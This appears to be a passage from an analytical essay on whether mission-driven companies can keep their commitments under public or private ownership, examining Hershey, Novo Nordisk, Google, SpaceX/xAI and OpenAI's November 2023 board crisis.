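The July figure was 21 times the standard deviation of the share's abnormal returns on ordinary days. Because they had only one company to study, Klick and Sitkoff checked whether Hershey's shares were simply volatile by running the same calculation on 600 randomly chosen days. The July and 18 September movements still stood out clearly, but the fall on the day of the injunction did not, because a movement that size had about a 9% probability of arising by chance.

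Klick and Sitkoff concluded from the July jump in the share price that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholders' wealth, including $850 million belonging to the school's trust. Both figures look too high, because Klick and Sitkoff multiplied the 25.5% rise by the company's value after the jump ($10.7 billion) instead of its value before it (about $8.5 billion). Using the earlier value, the gain was roughly $2.2 billion, and the trust's share of it was about $700 million.

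The gain is harder to interpret. Klick and Sitkoff treat it mainly as value lost through lax supervision, since trustees with over three-quarters of the votes could have demanded better management years earlier. But investors also bid up a share when they expect a buyer to overpay, or to save money by merging two businesses. Klick and Sitkoff acknowledge that they can't separate these causes. They also can't rule out that the trust had been asking the company to pursue something other than profit, in which case part of the gain was value given up for that other aim.

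The cause hardly matters to the trust, which could have collected the money either way, but it matters more once workers are counted too. If a buyer pays a premium because it expects to close a factory, part of the shareholders' gain is the workers' loss. Keeping the trust in control did not save jobs at Hershey for long. In 2007 the company announced that it would lay off 1,500 workers, close a third of its assembly lines and open a factory in Mexico.

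The blocked sale does not fit well with the argument that stock market investors weaken a company's mission, because the trustees and the investors both wanted the sale. It would probably have left the school richer and its money safer, and the people who stopped it were defending a town that the deed did not mention. A charity's public supervisor can therefore pull a company away from its controller's mission as well as hold it to that mission. This matters for OpenAI because state attorneys general also oversee the OpenAI Foundation.

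### Novo Nordisk's foundation dismisses a board

The Novo Nordisk Foundation dates from 1924, a year after the business began. Fried and Reiter list its four objectives. It must provide a stable basis for the commercial and research activities of Novo Nordisk and related companies. It also supports medical research, hospital research on diabetes in Denmark, and wider scientific, humanitarian and social purposes.

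The Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) reports that it owns more than 25% of Novo Nordisk's shares and has more than 70% of the votes, through an investment company called Novo Holdings. Only Novo Nordisk's B shares trade on the Copenhagen exchange. With 25% of the shares and 70% of the votes, the foundation would have, on average, about seven times as many votes per share as other shareholders.

In 2025 the foundation used those votes. Novo Nordisk was trying to revive sales of Wegovy, its weight-loss drug, and had recently replaced its chief executive with Mike Doustdar. The board and the foundation both wanted new directors but disagreed about how many. On 21 October the chair, Helge Lund, said the board had proposed adding "select, new competencies while also maintaining continuity", whereas the foundation wanted "a more extensive reconfiguration" (Novo Nordisk, 2025). Because they had failed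 to agree and the foundation controlled the majority of votes, the board called a special shareholders' meeting to settle the matter.

The foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, said that Doustdar needed new skills and perspectives on the board to carry out his plans. Because the market was moving so fast, Sørensen thought changing the board at once would be better for the company and its shareholders than waiting for the annual meeting in March. Fortune (2025) described the dispute as one over the pace of change. Board Stewardship's *Novo Nordisk Chair Helge Lund & Six Directors Resign Amid Board Dispute* (2025) reports that the foundation also cited the company's focus on the American market.

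Lund and six other directors left at the meeting on 14 November, 24 days after the announcement. They had held seven of the eight seats that shareholders fill. Kasim Kutay, the chief executive of Novo Holdings, held the eighth and stayed, as did four directors elected by employees. Novo Nordisk announced afterwards that Sørensen had become chair at the meeting. He had been the company's chief executive from 2000 to 2016, according to Fierce Pharma's *Novo Nordisk telegraphs board shake-up*, and he planned to serve as chair for two or three years and find a successor. He gave up the chair of Novo Holdings but kept that of the foundation. Novo Nordisk also announced that Mikael Dolsten, one of the foundation's candidates, had withdrawn before the meeting, and that the foundation had left the new board to find two more directors by March.

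The change had an obvious drawback for other shareholders, because the same man now led both the company's board and the foundation that is supposed to judge the board's work. Most of the directors who had just disagreed with the foundation were also gone. The election result doesn't show how many shareholders minded, because the foundation could have elected its candidates even if everyone else had voted against them.

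Hershey's published voting results have the same defect. PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at THE HERSHEY COMPANY*, a page from a network of responsible investors, describes a shareholder proposal that the company report the votes of each class separately. Separate reporting would show when a controller was acting against most other investors' wishes, but it would not let those investors stop the controller.

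### Denmark's other foundations

Novo Nordisk, like the brewer Carlsberg, is one of many successful Danish companies controlled by a foundation. Fried and Reiter draw on two pieces of research about such companies, one by the law professor Henry Hansmann and the economist Steen Thomsen, the other by the legal scholars Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg. Eldar and Ørberg divide companies controlled by nonprofits into "income-generating" companies, which exist to earn money for the nonprofit, and "socially-oriented" ones, which a nonprofit controls so that the business itself sticks to a mission. They put Novo Nordisk in the income-generating group and conclude that it maximizes the value of its cash flows much as its competitors do.

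This is evidence against the fear that a company must become inefficient if its controller has no owners of its own. But successful examples are weak evidence of how often the arrangement works. A founder is more likely to endow a foundation with a thriving company than with a struggling one, so foundation-owned companies may do well because they were strong to begin with. Today's examples also leave out companies that later collapsed or whose foundations sold their stakes. A fair comparison would start with every company that passed to a foundation in a given period, including the failures, and match each with an investor-owned company of similar age, size and profitability at that time.

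National law also affects which examples exist. Denmark has a statute specifically for foundations that own businesses. The United States has discouraged such foundations since 1969, when Congress prohibited private foundations from keeping excessive stakes in a business. Klick and Sitkoff note that the Hershey trust is exempt, and that Congress evidently created the exemption partly for the trust's benefit. The scarcity of American examples therefore doesn't show that the model fails in American markets, and an ordinary American foundation may not be able to copy Hershey's long-lived arrangement.

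### A controller that needs profit

Fried and Reiter think that neither company should reassure anyone about an AI developer with a mission guardian, because both charities want what the other investors want. Hershey's profits pay for the school, and Novo Nordisk's pay for research grants. They describe such a mission as "downstream of commercial success, not a competing claim". Novo Holdings similarly says that it improves people's health "by generating attractive long-term returns" for the foundation.

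An AI safety mission can require the opposite. If the Hershey trust controlled the developer described earlier, which finds a serious safety problem in a finished model, its trustees would consider how a release might affect future dividends. They might well delay it for fear of lawsuits or a ruined reputation. But if the model would harm strangers without hurting the company, the trustees would have no reason to delay, and their duty to the school would favor releasing it.

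The objection is right on the main point, but Fried and Reiter overstate the alignment. They write that the Hershey trustees' sole duty is to keep cash flowing to the trust and its beneficiaries, but since 2002 Pennsylvania has also required the trustees to consider the local economy. A charity with more money than it uses also has little reason to press for profit. Klick and Sitkoff report that the school had no more pupils at the start of 2005 than in 1963, although the trust had grown to $8.8 billion by mid-2005. Another $700 million would have made little difference to the school's daily work, which helps explain why ten trustees were willing to turn it down.

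Needing profit does not always stop a controller from giving it away. Like the founders of Ben & Jerry's, Novo Nordisk's foundation would bear only part of the cost of a cause that the company paid for. If it got the company to cut the price of Wegovy so that more patients could have it, the other shareholders would bear about three-quarters of the lost profit, whereas the foundation would bear the whole cost if it spent its own money on the same patients. A foundation concerned with health therefore has some incentive to pursue its mission through the company, partly at the other shareholders' expense. Hershey's trustees don't have this incentive, because cheaper chocolate would not serve their trust's educational purpose.

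Judging by Eldar and Ørberg's conclusion, the Danish foundation has resisted. Its first objective gives it a reason to, since a company that gives away its profits is not a stable financial basis. Danish law may also help. Fried and Reiter point out that it makes directors liable for losses they cause the company intentionally or negligently, whereas directors of a public benefit corporation may openly put other interests ahead of profit.

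These controllers differ from a safety guardian because their missions depend mainly on the company's money rather than its conduct. The Hershey school needs only the money. Novo Nordisk's foundation also relies mostly on the money, though the company's medicines directly affect its wider aim of improving health. An AI developer's mission is about how it builds and releases its product, so more revenue cannot make up for a bad decision. The OpenAI Foundation is a mixed case because it has both a large financial stake and power over safety decisions.

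### When controllers overrule the other shareholders

One objection to Fried and Reiter is that if these charities wanted the same things as other investors, they would seldom have to overrule them, yet both have done so. Hershey's trustees turned down an offer of $89 a share when the stock had recently traded at $62.50. In 2007 they publicly promised to keep control, which ended informal merger talks with Cadbury. In 2016 Hershey's board rejected a $23 billion offer from the snack maker Mondelez, and Mondelez could not have won without the trust's votes. Novo Nordisk's foundation removed directors it had helped to elect.

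The refusals to sell are the best support for this reply. A takeover premium is often the largest single gain shareholders ever get, and a controller that will not sell denies it to them, possibly forever. Fried and Reiter say the Danish foundation meets its first objective simply by keeping control of the board, which deters takeovers and makes activist campaigns all but impossible. They consider this consistent with investors' interests, but an investor who wants to sell to the highest bidder may disagree.

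When the two boards changed, however, both controllers wanted faster growth, and neither told a board to earn less for the sake of a school or a laboratory. In October 2007 the chair of Hershey's trustees complained, as an activist fund might have, that the share price had grown at half the rate of the S&P 500 since January 2002. The trust then replaced several of the company's directors. Novo Nordisk's foundation was also impatient for growth, and Deccan Herald reported the dispute there as a disagreement over strategy.

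These companies are strong evidence on one part of the argument about listings. Investors will buy shares that give them almost no say over the board, and will keep holding them after the controller has overruled them. The pressure that the argument predicts did not remove either controller, because neither depended on anyone else's votes. But each controller would also lose money if it was wrong to overrule the other shareholders, a reassurance that an AI safety guardian may be unable to offer.

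## Google and SpaceX: AI developers controlled by founders on the stock market

Living founders control Google and SpaceX, two frontier AI developers on the stock market. Larry Page and Sergey Brin have a little over half the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Elon Musk has about 82% at SpaceX. These founders can change their minds, whereas the charities that control Hershey and Novo Nordisk have written purposes that the people running them cannot easily change. Neither Google nor SpaceX is a PBC or has a mission guardian, so they show how well founders' votes alone protect a commitment. Anthropic's founders also hold a controlling share and are relying partly on the same protection.

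### How a minority of shares gives a majority of votes

When Google listed in August 2004, Page and Brin told investors in their *Founders' IPO Letter* that the usual form of public ownership "may jeopardize the independence and focused objectivity" behind the company's success. They were worried about quarterly targets and hostile takeovers. They declined to forecast earnings, and compared managers who chase short-term targets to a dieter who steps on the scale every half hour. Under the heading "Don't be evil", they wrote that a company that does good would serve its shareholders better in the long term, "even if we forgo some short term gains", but this reasoning doesn't cover good deeds that lose money permanently.

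The public bought Class A shares, with one vote each. The founders and many other early holders had Class B shares, with ten. If one person owns a fraction *f* of such a company, all in Class B, and everyone else holds Class A, that person's share of the votes is:

10*f* / (1 + 9*f*)

This passes one half when *f* passes 1/11, so a little over 9% of the shares is enough for control.

Google's founders started with less control than this suggests, because other insiders also had Class B shares. Suppose a company has 100 shares. The founders own 10 and early investors own 20, all Class B with ten votes each, and the public owns 70 Class A shares with one vote each. The founders have 100 of the 370 votes, or 27%. Class B shares generally turn into Class A when their owners sell them on the market. Once the early investors have sold, their 20 shares carry 20 votes instead of 200, and the founders'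 same 10 shares carry 100 of the 190 votes, or 53%.

Page and Brin told investors that they expected to gain "increasingly significant control" as shares changed hands. Just after the IPO, they and Eric Schmidt, then the chief executive, had 37.6% of the votes. Only new shares, which Google issued to pay employees and buy companies, still threatened the founders' control. In 2012 Google proposed a third class of shares with no votes. Each shareholder would receive one non-voting share for every share they held, so the founders could sell half their holding without losing any votes. In Google's *2011 Founders' Letter*, they defended the change by recalling that the original structure was meant to keep management in control of "Google's destiny". Some shareholders sued and later settled, but they could not have voted the plan down because the founders had enough votes to pass it. On the tenth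 anniversary of the IPO, Fortune (2014) observed that Google was still the founders' company.

### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

In 2017 Google began working on Project Maven, a US Defense Department program that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Employees found out, and in the spring of 2018 more than 3,000 of them signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to cancel the work. About a dozen resigned. At the start of June, Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract.

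A week later, on 7 June 2018, Pichai published a set of AI principles, including a list of applications that Google would not pursue. The list covered weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people, surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, technologies likely to cause overall harm, and technologies whose purpose breaks international law or violates human rights. Pichai said that Google would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and search and rescue.

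Google may have lost some business because of the pledge. In October 2018 it dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some government certifications the contract required, so it might well have lost anyway. In 2022, with the pledge still in force, Google won a place in the successor program, worth up to $9 billion, alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. The pledge was therefore much narrower than a refusal to work for the military.

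On 4 February 2025 Google published new principles without the list. In them Google promises human oversight, due diligence and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but it names no application that it will refuse to build. James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, wrote in a blog post that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that there was a "global competition taking place for AI leadership". They thought democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, supports national security. They didn't explain why this required Google to drop its bans on weapons and surveillance.

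### Who wanted the pledge, and who wanted it gone

Employees were clearly the main force behind the 2018 pledge, and the founders do not seem to have driven it. *The New York Times* reported that Brin told staff during the protests that it was better for peace if militaries were intertwined with international companies like Google than if they relied only on nationalistic defense contractors. Google's management gave way because it did not want to lose the engineers, who had almost no shareholder votes but could easily find other jobs.

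By 2025 employees had less leverage. Google had laid off about 12,000 people in 2023. In April 2024 it fired around 50 workers after protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and Pichai told staff that the office was not a place to fight over disruptive issues.

Shareholders appear to have played no role in the removal of the pledge. They had no way to force it, and those who put proposals about AI on Alphabet's ballot in 2024 mostly wanted more caution. One group asked for formal board oversight of AI, and another asked for a report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation. The company opposed both proposals, and both failed. Founder control therefore also protects managers from shareholders who think they take the mission too lightly.

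Less direct market pressure was also weak. Alphabet did not need to sell shares to pay for its AI work, and in 2024 it spent about $62 billion buying back its own shares. Investors' reaction to the new principles is hard to judge from the share price, because Alphabet published its quarterly results on the same day. The shares fell about 7% the next day, but disappointing cloud revenue and a plan to spend $75 billion on infrastructure are much more likely causes than a change to an ethics policy.

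Competition and government demand are more plausible explanations, and Manyika and Hassabis cited versions of both. OpenAI, which was private, had removed an explicit ban on military uses from its policies in January 2024, and Meta, which was listed, opened its models to American defense agencies that November. Google's move therefore looks like part of an industry-wide change that did not depend on stock market investors.

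Direct military revenue was probably a small part of the appeal. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, which is less than 0.1% of Alphabet's annual revenue. Larger cloud contracts could follow, and Google may also have wanted good relations with a new administration while the government was pursuing antitrust cases against it, though this is speculation. Google was rich enough to keep the pledge despite these pressures, but its managers chose to drop it, and the founders allowed this although they could have prevented it.

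*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that despite their different legal structures they "all ultimately move to the beat of the market". Google's history fits this conclusion if "the market" means competition among AI companies for customers, but much less well if it means the stock market.

### xAI's time as a benefit corporation

Musk's AI company, xAI, began with a stronger legal commitment than Google ever had. It was formed on 9 March 2023, according to Nevada's business portal, SilverFlume (2023). In late 2023 the press reported that it was a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of a PBC. *Elon Musk’s xAI Jumps on the Bandwagon of Rich Startups ‘Benefiting Humanity’*, in Gizmodo, gives its stated purpose as having a "material positive impact" on society and the environment. The Decoder reported that xAI would have to publish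 an annual report on its public impact, a stricter rule than Delaware's.

xAI gave up its benefit status in May 2024, after about fourteen months, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which relays an investigation by CNBC. The company had not filed the impact reports, and it did not announce the change. A year later, Musk's lawyer in a lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its mission was still calling xAI a public benefit corporation.

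The month after xAI dropped its benefit status, it began running dozens of gas turbines to power its data center in Memphis. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, later threatened and then brought legal action over the pollution. Keeping benefit status would probably not have stopped the turbines. As with a Delaware PBC, the directors would only have had to weigh the interests of people living nearby, and those people could not have sued them for failing to do so.

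Private investors may have wanted the change, since xAI announced a $6 billion funding round later the same month, but there is no public evidence that they asked for it. The stock market can't have caused it directly, because xAI was still two years from being part of a listed company. For most of that time, few outsiders knew that xAI had dropped the status. A listed company would have had to tell its shareholders about such a change to its charter, so the public would have known. It would usually have needed a shareholder vote too, though Musk's control would have made that a formality.

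### SpaceX goes public

Musk had combined three companies by the time of the listing. xAI acquired X, the social network formerly called Twitter, on 28 March 2025, and SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Moon (2026) reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* that the AI business took the name SpaceXAI in July.

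SpaceX filed confidentially with the SEC on 1 April and publicly on 20 May (Axios, *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out*, 2026). On 11 June it priced its shares at $135, which valued the company at $1.77 trillion (The Daily Record, *Musk’s SpaceX prices record $75B IPO at $135 a share*, 2026). Trading began on the Nasdaq the next day. The offering initially raised $75 billion, and the total rose to $85.7 billion when the underwriters exercised an option to buy more shares (SpaceX, *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering*, 2026). In return, the new investors received a little under 5% of the company.

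SpaceX's voting terms resemble Google's, with one vote for a Class A share and ten for a Class B share, but Class B holders also elect a majority of the board as a separate group. If SpaceX issued enough new shares to reduce Musk's total below half the votes, he would still choose most of the directors as long as he held most of the Class B votes. Fortune (2026) adds that only a vote of the Class B shares can remove him as chief executive, as chairman or from the board, so in practice he could not be removed without his consent.

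Musk's economic stake is much larger than the Google example would suggest. IBTimes UK's *Musk to Seize Total Control of SpaceX IPO* says that before the offering he held 12.3% of the common stock and 93.6% of the Class B shares, which together gave him 85.1% of the votes. The first figure seems to refer to Class A shares, in which case he owned about half the company. A group of fund overseers, writing before SpaceX published its filing, put his stake at 42%. By either estimate, Musk would bear more than 40% of the cost of any cause that SpaceX paid for.

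SpaceX is a strong example of founder control protecting an expensive mission, and investors have so far accepted it. The company's stated mission is to make life multiplanetary, understand the universe and "extend the light of consciousness to the stars". It had accumulated losses of $41.3 billion by the end of March 2026, including $4.27 billion in the first quarter of that year, Fortune (2026) reported. Shareholders who would prefer a profitable satellite internet business to a city on Mars can sell their shares, but Musk's control prevents them from forcing him to change the company's plans.

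### AI safety in SpaceX's prospectus

In the risk factors of its June filing, SpaceX treats the safety of Grok, its family of AI models, mainly as a legal and commercial matter. It describes a "Spicy" image mode and an "Unhinged" voice mode, which it designed to be less reserved than its standard products, and acknowledges that they carry higher risks of explicit content, misinformation, and exploitative or nonconsensual imagery. It also discloses that authorities in the United States and abroad were investigating allegations that people had used its AI products to make nonconsensual explicit images and sexualized content depicting children. SpaceX had already lost access to some markets because of regulatory action.

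SpaceX warns in the same pages that new laws might force it to restrict or discontinue its less constrained modes, which could hurt its results. The prospectus therefore presents both the possible harms and the laws meant to prevent them as risks to the business. This is partly because a prospectus has to tell investors about such risks. Still, a company with a strong safety commitment might have used the document to say when it would hold a feature back. In discussing these modes, SpaceX says that they give users "greater flexibility and control".

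The disclosures are more useful to regulators, journalists and people suing the company than to shareholders. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* reports that SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, complained that SpaceX had left out important facts about xAI. These included Musk's statement in March that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up" after a series of departures. SOC's letter suggested that the AI business might be worth less than SpaceX's accounts implied. Buyers also had reason to care how SpaceX would use their money. Fortune (2026) reported before the offering that SpaceX had committed more than three-quarters of the expected proceeds to paying for radio spectrum and repaying debt, some of it held by X and investors in xAI.

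### How common multi-class listings are, and how they perform

Google's structure was unusual in 2004. Only three of the 61 technology companies that listed in the United States that year had more than one class of shares, according to *Initial Public Offerings* (Ritter, 2026), by Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida. Combined, his annual figures show that 4.8% of technology companies that listed from 1980 to 2004 had more than one class, compared with 9.6% from 2005 to 2014 and 41% from 2015 to 2025. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed had more than one class, as did 37 of the 90 companies that listed across all industries.

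He also compares returns over the three years after listing, measured from the first day's closing price. The last column of the table compares each company with an established one that has a similar market value and ratio of accounting value to market value.

| Companies listed 1980–2024 | Number | Average three-year return | Relative to the market, in points | Relative to similar companies, in points |
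|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, multi-class | 309 | 42.7% | +13.8 | +18.6 |
| Technology, single-class | 3,025 | 19.7% | −15.4 | −2.4 |
| Other industries, multi-class | 615 | 22.9% | −17.1 | −12.1 |
| Other industries, single-class | 5,304 | 17.0% | −25.8 | −13.8 |

Among technology companies the gap is large, at 21 points in the last column. It almost disappears outside technology on the same measure, so there is reason to doubt that unequal votes improve performance by themselves. The more likely explanation is that founders of unusually promising companies can insist on keeping control because investors are eager to buy anyway. Consistent with this, *The Rise of Dual-Class Stock IPOs* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) links the rise of founder control to changes in the availability of financing, and finds it more common in younger companies with valuable patents. It also suggests another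 motive, that founders use the structure to commit themselves to a long-term strategy.

Ritter's averages also stop after three years, when most founders are still in charge and enthusiastic. But they show that investors who bought multi-class technology shares did well on average, so founders who want this structure have little reason to fear that investors will penalize them for it.

Large institutions have objected to unequal voting rights for years. The fund overseers who wrote to SpaceX called one vote per share a "hallmark of sound corporate governance", and complained that shareholders would carry most of the economic risk without a say in how Musk ran the company. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents many American pension funds, wants unequal votes to expire within seven years of a listing. In 2017 S&P Dow Jones Indices stopped admitting new multi-class companies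 to the S&P 500, which many funds copy automatically, but it dropped the rule in 2023. The institutions' difficulty, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, is that the companies that most investors want to own especially favor these structures. A fund that refuses to buy them gives up some of the best-performing shares on the market, and the founders can find another buyer.

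### Commitments that depend on the founders

Founder control protected Google and xAI from shareholders who might have wanted them to drop their commitments, but both companies dropped them anyway. Page and Brin had enough votes to insist that Google keep its pledge, and Musk had enough to keep xAI a benefit corporation, but having those votes gave them no reason to use them that way.

In 2004, Page and Brin cited three family-controlled newspaper companies as evidence that unequal voting rights help a company keep to its values. Two of the families later sold. The Bancroft family had enough votes to block a sale of Dow Jones, publisher of *The Wall Street Journal*, for as long as it wanted to. It at first resisted a $60-a-share offer from Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation in 2007, but the shares had been trading at about $36, and within three months enough of the family had agreed to sell.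 The Graham family's company sold *The Washington Post* to Jeff Bezos in 2013. Only the family behind *The New York Times* still has control.

Google had a chance to give someone else a say over its AI. When it bought DeepMind in 2014, the laboratory's founders obtained a promise that the military would not use their technology. They then spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, partly because they thought a single corporation should not control very powerful AI. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks without agreeing to one. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, lists Google DeepMind as a for-profit company within Google. Hassabis, one of the founders who obtained the promise, co-wrote the 2025 post that explained Google's new principles.

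## OpenAI in 2023: nonprofit control under private investors

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days he had his job back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving. OpenAI was a private company at the time, and its investors had agreed in writing that its mission came before their returns. If private ownership makes mission control workable, those terms should have made it easy at OpenAI.

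### The structure investors accepted in 2019

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. Its founders included Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever. In August 2017 one of its AI systems beat an elite human player at a video game. Sutskever later testified that the win made the founders realize they would "need a big computer" (Piedmont Exedra, 2026). They discussed for-profit structures that could pay for one, but Musk insisted on control and a majority of the economic interest. They could not agree, and he left the board in early 2018.

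In March 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary, which OpenAI (2019) called a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn up to a fixed multiple of their stake, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their money, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. A cap that high barely weakens the profit motive until a company becomes enormously valuable, because an investor whose stake has grown fivefold wants it to grow tenfold as much as any other investor would.

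The nonprofit's control mattered more than the cap on investors' returns. Its board ran the subsidiary and chose its own successors, so investors elected no directors. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the company, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the mission came first, even if it cost them their whole stake. OpenAI also said it was willing to merge with an organization that shared its values, to avoid a dangerous race, even if investors received nothing.

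In its investment documents, OpenAI warned that it would be wise to view any investment "in the spirit of a donation", since nobody could know what role money would play once artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed.

Microsoft invested anyway, in 2019, 2021 and 2023, for a total of $13 billion. It ended up with 49% of the company but no vote on its directors. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that access to OpenAI's technology was central to Microsoft's willingness to invest. In return for cash and custom-built supercomputers, Microsoft got a license to build products from that technology, the right to place 20 of its own employees at OpenAI, and a say in "major decisions" that affected commercialization. According to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, the board kept the sole power to decide when OpenAI had reached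 AGI, at which point Microsoft's license would end.

Microsoft had made the kind of deal that private investors would be expected to make under the argument about listings. It got no votes, but what it got instead proved very useful in a fight with the nonprofit.

### Five days in November

By the autumn of 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Brockman (the chair) and Sutskever (the chief scientist) worked at OpenAI. The three outside members were Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive; Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

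On Friday, 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman, and they told him at noon on a video call. The board announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its ability to do its job, but it gave no examples. It also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned a few hours later. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that three researchers also left that day, including the head of a team that evaluated risks from AI. Microsoft had only a few minutes' notice of the dismissal.

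Over the weekend Microsoft, the investment firm Thrive Capital and OpenAI's own executives pressed the board to bring Altman back. Meanwhile, the directors held brief talks with Anthropic about a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever testified in October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*) that he had been very unhappy about the idea, that the other directors were much more supportive, and that Anthropic raised practical obstacles. OpenAI had told investors in 2019 that it might do something similar.

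On Sunday the board appointed another interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming site Twitch. The board told employees that dismissing Altman was "the only path to advance and defend the mission". Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would join it, along with colleagues, to lead a new AI research team. According to The American Bazaar, Nadella testified that within 24 hours of the dismissal Microsoft had finished the legal work for a subsidiary that could hire them and much of OpenAI's staff.

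On Monday about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati signed it, and so did Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier.

On Wednesday, 22 November, the board announced that Altman would return as chief executive. D'Angelo was the only director to stay, and two new ones joined him. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

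### What the directors said under oath

The directors gave their fullest account of why they fired Altman in the spring of 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) quotes Toner as saying that there was "no one single cause", but a pattern of behavior related to Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) report that she learned ChatGPT was out from screenshots on Twitter, and that this didn't surprise her because she was used to the board not knowing much.

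McCauley testified that OpenAI had seemed "structured to resist pressure from investors" when she joined. But the structure relied on executives to keep the board informed, and The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported her saying that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Altman rejected these descriptions and told the jury that he was honest and trustworthy.

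Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He told the lawyers he had waited until most directors were not obviously friendly with Altman, which happened after several others left the board in quick succession. At the outside directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying".

Much of the memo was secondhand. Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever did not check her accounts with the other people involved. One accusation concerned what Altman had told her about an internal safety review of a new model, GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever admitted that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

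The central complaint rests on more than his memo. Murati testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Both she and Sutskever had started competing companies by then, which is a reason for caution. But Sutskever owned a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026), so he had a great deal to lose by damaging it.

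### Why legal control was not enough

The board could dismiss anyone at OpenAI, and no investor could remove a director, but the board could not stop employees from leaving. If everyone who signed the letter had left, the directors would still have controlled the company, but it would have had only about 70 employees.

Microsoft made the staff's threat to resign unusually credible. Researchers who leave a company normally lose access to its models and computers, but Microsoft already had a license to OpenAI's technology and supplied its computing power, so the staff could have continued much the same work at Microsoft. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director whom Musk's lawyers called as a witness, recalled Nadella saying that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". The board's power to declare AGI did not help, because nobody thought OpenAI had built AGI.

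According to Courthouse News, Nadella testified that he feared a mass departure and wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or working for Google or Musk. Microsoft's offer therefore protected its investment whether or not Altman got his job back.

The employees also had money at stake. Thrive was preparing to lead a purchase of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. The employees could not sell on a stock exchange, so the surest way to protect the value of their shares was to get the dismissal reversed.

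It is hard to know how much the financial stakes mattered. Sutskever said he had not been concerned about losing his equity that weekend. He changed sides because he feared that the instability would destroy OpenAI, and he called the reinstatement "a Hail Mary". Murati, whose complaints fill Sutskever's memo, wanted Altman back because OpenAI was at risk of falling apart and the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted". Employees could sign the letter because they cared about money, admired Altman, or were angry that nobody would tell them what he had done.

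The board weakened its own position by acting in secret. Sutskever sent his memo only to the outside directors, as a disappearing email, because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions he would "find a way to make them disappear". The secrecy made the vote possible, but it left hardly anyone outside the boardroom ready to defend the result. Nadella could not get a clear explanation from the directors and called the episode "amateur city". Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. Looking back, he thought the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced.

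The board might have won if it had secured Murati's support beforehand and told employees what it knew, because fewer of them might then have signed the letter. The case shows that a guardian needs the support of enough employees to keep the company running, but it doesn't prove that a workforce can always overturn a guardian's decision.

### Overreach, weakness or a breakdown of trust

Events after the dismissal best support Fried and Reiter's theory that guardians are dangerous because they answer to nobody. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die. One of them replied that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". Sutskever remembered Toner making the point even more bluntly. He said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but definitely not these. Fried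 and Reiter doubt that directors who answered to people with money at risk would have caused such a crisis.

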